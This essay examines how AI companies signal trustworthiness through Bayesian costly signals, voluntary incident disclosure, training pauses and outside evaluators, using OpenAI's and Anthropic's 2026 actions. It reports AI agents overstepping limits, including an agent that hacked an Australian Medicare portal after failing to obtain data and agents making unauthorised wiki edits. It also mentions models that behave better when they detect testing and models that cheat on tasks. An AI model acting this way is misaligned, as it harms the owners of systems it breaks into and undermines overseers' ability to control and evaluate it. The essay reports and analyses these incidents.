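The same reasoning applies to a company that warns of a danger. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI model is dangerous, and the company would issue a warning 90% of the time if it were and 60% of the time if it were not, because a warning also advertises how powerful the model is. Of 100 such models, 10 are dangerous, and the company warns about nine of them. It also warns about 54 of the other 90. Only nine of the 63 warnings are about real dangers, so a warning raises the listener's belief from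 10% to about 14%.

Now suppose the company does something expensive, such as keeping the model off the market for months, which it would do 50% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it were not. The same calculation raises the listener's belief to about 53%.

The same calculation applies to reassurance. A company with an unsafe model will usually advertise it as safe, but it will rarely let hostile inspectors in and allow them to publish their findings. The figures in the table are illustrative.

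| Act | Claim it supports | Belief before | Chance of the act if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | The model is dangerous | 10% | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Months off the market | The model is dangerous | 10% | 50% | 5% | 53% |
| Advertisement | The model is safe | 50% | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Open inspection | The model is safe | 50% | 60% | 10% | 86% |

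A company's sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if it would deter an insincere company. A company with a dangerous model can afford a $10 million commercial as easily as a company with a safe one. The public also has to be able to confirm that the company did what it announced and see what it gave up.

A costly signal makes a claim more believable, which isn't always what the company wants. The listener who now puts the danger at 53% may think the company is more honest, but also thinks its product is five times as likely to be dangerous as they did before. People can therefore come to trust a company's statements more while feeling less comfortable with its product.

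### OpenAI's list of its own failures

In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki about coding and made more than 15,000 edits to it since mid-May. It also reported that OpenAI had known for weeks but had not disclosed it while the company was being criticized for the Hugging Face break-in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI replied that it had not disclosed the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", but agreed that it was "past time" to set standards for such decisions.

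On 16 September OpenAI published those standards with six reports of misbehaviour, which news organisations described differently. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentioned in its headline that the company had vowed to track such behaviour more closely. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* (2026) kept to OpenAI's cautious wording. The headline of Forlini (2026), *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, credited the company with openness but also used the alarming phrase "going rogue".

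By 16 October the list had grown to 19 cases, in which AI agents generally went beyond what their testers wanted or allowed. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI identified or published them months later, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI had rated two of the newest cases "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. Coverage included the delay even when OpenAI broke the news itself.

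Psychologists have studied whether it helps to reveal damaging information before someone else does, which they call "stealing thunder". In mock trials in the early 1990s, Kipling Williams and colleagues found that damaging evidence did a defendant less harm if his own side revealed it before the prosecution could. In 2005, Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found that readers thought a company more credible when it announced its own crisis than when someone else did. These experiments used invented cases and measured immediate reactions. An AI company that repeatedly publishes failures while it continues to sell the technology may not get the same benefit each time.

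The costly-signal argument suggests that a company earns more trust by disclosing a failure before the press does. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reader gives a company a 30% chance of being candid. A candid company would reveal a failure that nobody else knew about 60% of the time, and a secretive one 10% of the time, so a voluntary disclosure raises the reader's estimate to 72%. Once a newspaper has the story, a candid company would admit the failure 95% of the time and a secretive one 80%, because denial would be risky. An admission then raises the estimate to only 34%. By this reasoning, OpenAI earned little trust by explaining the wiki episode after Reuters exposed it, and its six September reports could have earned more if they had not come less than two weeks after the Reuters story.

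Voluntary disclosure also puts an open company at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies each have 20 incidents, and one publishes all 20 while the other publishes two. Anyone who judges by the headlines will think the open company is far more dangerous. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events like these, and that "voluntary disclosure has its limits". He wanted stronger laws, which would remove much of the advantage of not disclosing.

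The Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times also asked Congress to require disclosure, but only in confidential reports. These would help regulators spot patterns without giving attackers a guide, but they could do little for public trust because the public would not see them. The editorial is some evidence that published details can calm people, because it drew on follow-up analyses of the "rogue" incidents. Those analyses found that weak oversight and engineering flaws were more to blame than mysterious new abilities, and the editorial concluded that known security practices could deal with the problems.

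Pew's February 2026 question about confidence in AI companies provides a baseline for measuring the effect on trust. Repeating it would show whether trust had changed since the disclosures, but not which event changed it. A survey experiment could test the effect of disclosure more directly by describing the same incident to randomly assigned groups as revealed by the company, a newspaper or a government. It would need to ask separately how dangerous people think AI is and whether they believe what the company tells them, because a single question about AI would not separate fear of the technology from trust in the company.

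### The Australian Medicare breach

OpenAI was not the first to tell the public about its best-known incident outside the United States. In June the company was internally testing an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent was researching medical spending and, after failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the aftermath using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

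| Date in Australia (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tip-offs | 83 |
| 11 September | Government staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
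| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public | 97 |

OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach because it failed to detect it until it reviewed billions of test and training runs. The further 29 days it took to email the agency did more damage to its reputation for candour. OpenAI attributed that gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Albanese objected to the delay and to the use of a public mailbox. He said that Sam Altman had conceded that OpenAI's procedures "were not up to scratch here", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, which counted from 18 June, the US date.

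The breach did little direct harm. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had opened patient records. It also lists far worse earlier breaches in Australia, including the 2022 attack on the insurer Medibank, which exposed the data of about 9.7 million people. Yet Albanese raised the Medicare breach in New York during the United Nations General Assembly, and the government set up a taskforce to consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Slovic's research on unfamiliar technologies would predict this reaction.

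OpenAI published its six reports six days after it emailed the Australian agency, and left out the Medicare breach. The omission was defensible, because publishing a weakness before the owner has fixed it would help attackers. OpenAI's new rules put cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track" for this reason. Australian officials also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. But the security risk came only from telling the public, so OpenAI could have telephoned a minister in August without helping any attacker.

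The Australian government shared the blame. Its systems did not detect the intrusion, staff checked the mailbox only once a day, and news of the breach took nine days to get from the mailbox to the prime minister's office. Albanese said the investigation would cover the government's failure to notice the breach. Australians learned all this from a government that was criticising OpenAI, so they had little reason to credit the company with openness, even though it had reported its own agent when no one else had detected the intrusion.

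### Pauses and delays

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI wrote that it needed the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run would stay on hold. Altman said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning their behaviour did not always match what people intended.

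Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented the pause as a contest that OpenAI had lost. Anthropic told Axios that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. A rival can thus make a company's restraint look like an admission of fault. Axios also pointed out that neither company was stopping. Two weeks is a modest sacrifice. The suspended run could be a much larger one, but to judge that, outsiders would need to know how long the suspension lasted and what OpenAI would otherwise have gained.

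On 30 November, Anthropic announced a longer delay, postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeats the chief executive's case for slowing down and sets out principles for a law. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks was "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company had already moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, so Anthropic would make up some of the lost time.

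Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, but this is weak evidence that investors thought the delay would cost little. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile post by a software developer who uses Anthropic's products, noted that the stock was joining a major group of share indexes at that day's close, which forces some funds to buy it. Most of the news was also five weeks old, because Anthropic had told investors in its October filing that it had delayed pretraining "for more than a month".

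Tech Trenches asked how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened, since outsiders had not seen the original date and would not see training begin. The filing is a partial answer, because investors can sue over a false statement in it, which makes lying there much riskier than lying in an essay. Even Tech Trenches believed that Anthropic had moved something. The paragraph in the filing's risk factors is better evidence of the delay than the essay that made headlines.

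The post also complained that Anthropic's warnings always arrive near a product launch or a fundraising event. In the autumn of 2026, though, even a statement on a randomly chosen day would usually have looked suspicious. The company released models on 22 September and 9 November, filed to sell shares on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. Of the 80 days from 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing, to 30 November, 66 fell within ten days of one of those events.

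Forecasters objected instead that the delay would achieve little. The AI Futures Project, which studies how fast AI may advance, modelled the six-week delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is about 5% to 7% of the delay, and Anthropic's research would continue in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. Lifland and his colleagues want an immediate pause in AI research, so they have a reason to judge smaller measures inadequate. But they thought better of Anthropic's other promise, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones. If Anthropic consistently kept that promise, they expected the full automation of AI research to arrive about two weeks later.

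Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was also unimpressed by the 14 days. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he corrected the lower speed to 85.

These estimates measure how much safer the delay makes the world, not how much Anthropic sacrifices. A company could prove its sincerity by burning a billion dollars in public without making anyone safer. But the two are related here, because if the delay barely slows Anthropic's progress, it also gives up little of the company's lead, and a company that cared only about its image would be willing to make that sacrifice. The engineers' change of jobs is probably a larger sacrifice than the postponed start, and journalists could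 check it by talking to them.

In October 2025, a year before the delay, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), drawing on long experience of corporate spin, judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei were not faking their fears.

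Sincerity does not fully answer Sacks, since people can honestly believe in a rule that also benefits them. The better test is whom the restraint binds. A company seeking regulatory capture would favour rules for the whole industry and avoid limits that applied only to itself. Anthropic's six weeks and 14 days bind only Anthropic, which counts against Sacks's theory, though not by much if they cost the company little. In the rest of his essay, Amodei asks Congress for testing, evaluators and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. This fits Sacks's theory better, because a company that has just raised $81 billion can bear those costs more easily than a newcomer.

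Anthropic's lobbying gave Sacks's side more to criticize. According to Tech Trenches, *Politico* reported in October that the company had been promoting a draft bill that would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. An Anthropic official soon said the company would revise that part. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Readers who compare the draft bill with the essay may conclude that Anthropic listened to its critics, or that it asks for one thing in public and another in private.

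Pollsters had no time to measure how the November delay affected trust before the first week of December. CARMA's counts of coverage suggest that talking about restraint has helped make Anthropic more visible, but people can notice a company without trusting it. According to Brett Neely of NPR, the public sees people at every level of AI companies call the technology scary and ask for regulation, then "keep shipping new releases, like, almost weekly". Customers can't see a postponed training run, but they had received two new versions of Claude in the three weeks before the delay was announced.

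### Outside evaluators

Amodei said that giving evaluators employee-like access was the key step in making promises to slow down verifiable, and he compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, welcomed this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete. An evaluator who can look wherever she likes and publish what she finds would be close to the open inspection in the illustrative table.

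In practice, evaluators have much less freedom. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that no common standards govern what they may see or publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models know about dangerous biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine its Astra model before release but received four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its work and published the conditions, so readers could at least see how limited the test was.

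Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, blamed the companies, which "have all the bargaining power", and said only a law could change this. An evaluator who complains too much may not get access to the next model.

Independent evaluators are also hard to find in such a small field. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to companies. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies. These disclosures are evidence of METR's candor,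 because each gives critics a reason to discount its findings.

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and reported in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That should worry anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly, but Anthropic could also show the finding to investors. Like a warning about a dangerous model, it therefore does not prove that an evaluator can publish something a company would hate. Tech Trenches added that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called the promise of employee-like access excellent but thought it had not entirely survived, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect.

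Evaluators told NPR that the tests predict real behaviour poorly, which also limits the usefulness of access. Some models can now detect when they are being tested and may behave better because of it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, still thought the findings valuable. He saw strong evidence that current systems that cheat on tasks are not pursuing long-term goals of their own. This specific reassurance came from someone with nothing to sell, but it received far less attention than the estimates of extinction risk.

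Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and colleagues at Harvard, examines whether AI companies act on what evaluators find. They collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those findings, or 86%, they could find no specific public response from the company, such as a new safeguard that it attributed to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, so the study does not show that they ignored 86% of the warnings, but fixes the public doesn't know about can't earn its trust.

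Outsiders can lend credibility, since CARMA's survey found academics to be the most trusted voices on AI. But the citizens' board that raised trust in Slovic's study also had the legal power to shut the nuclear plant. SecureBio had no power to hold back Astra when it ran out of time. In his November essay, Amodei proposed giving the government the power to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Only Congress can grant that power, although Anthropic can invite evaluators in whenever it likes.
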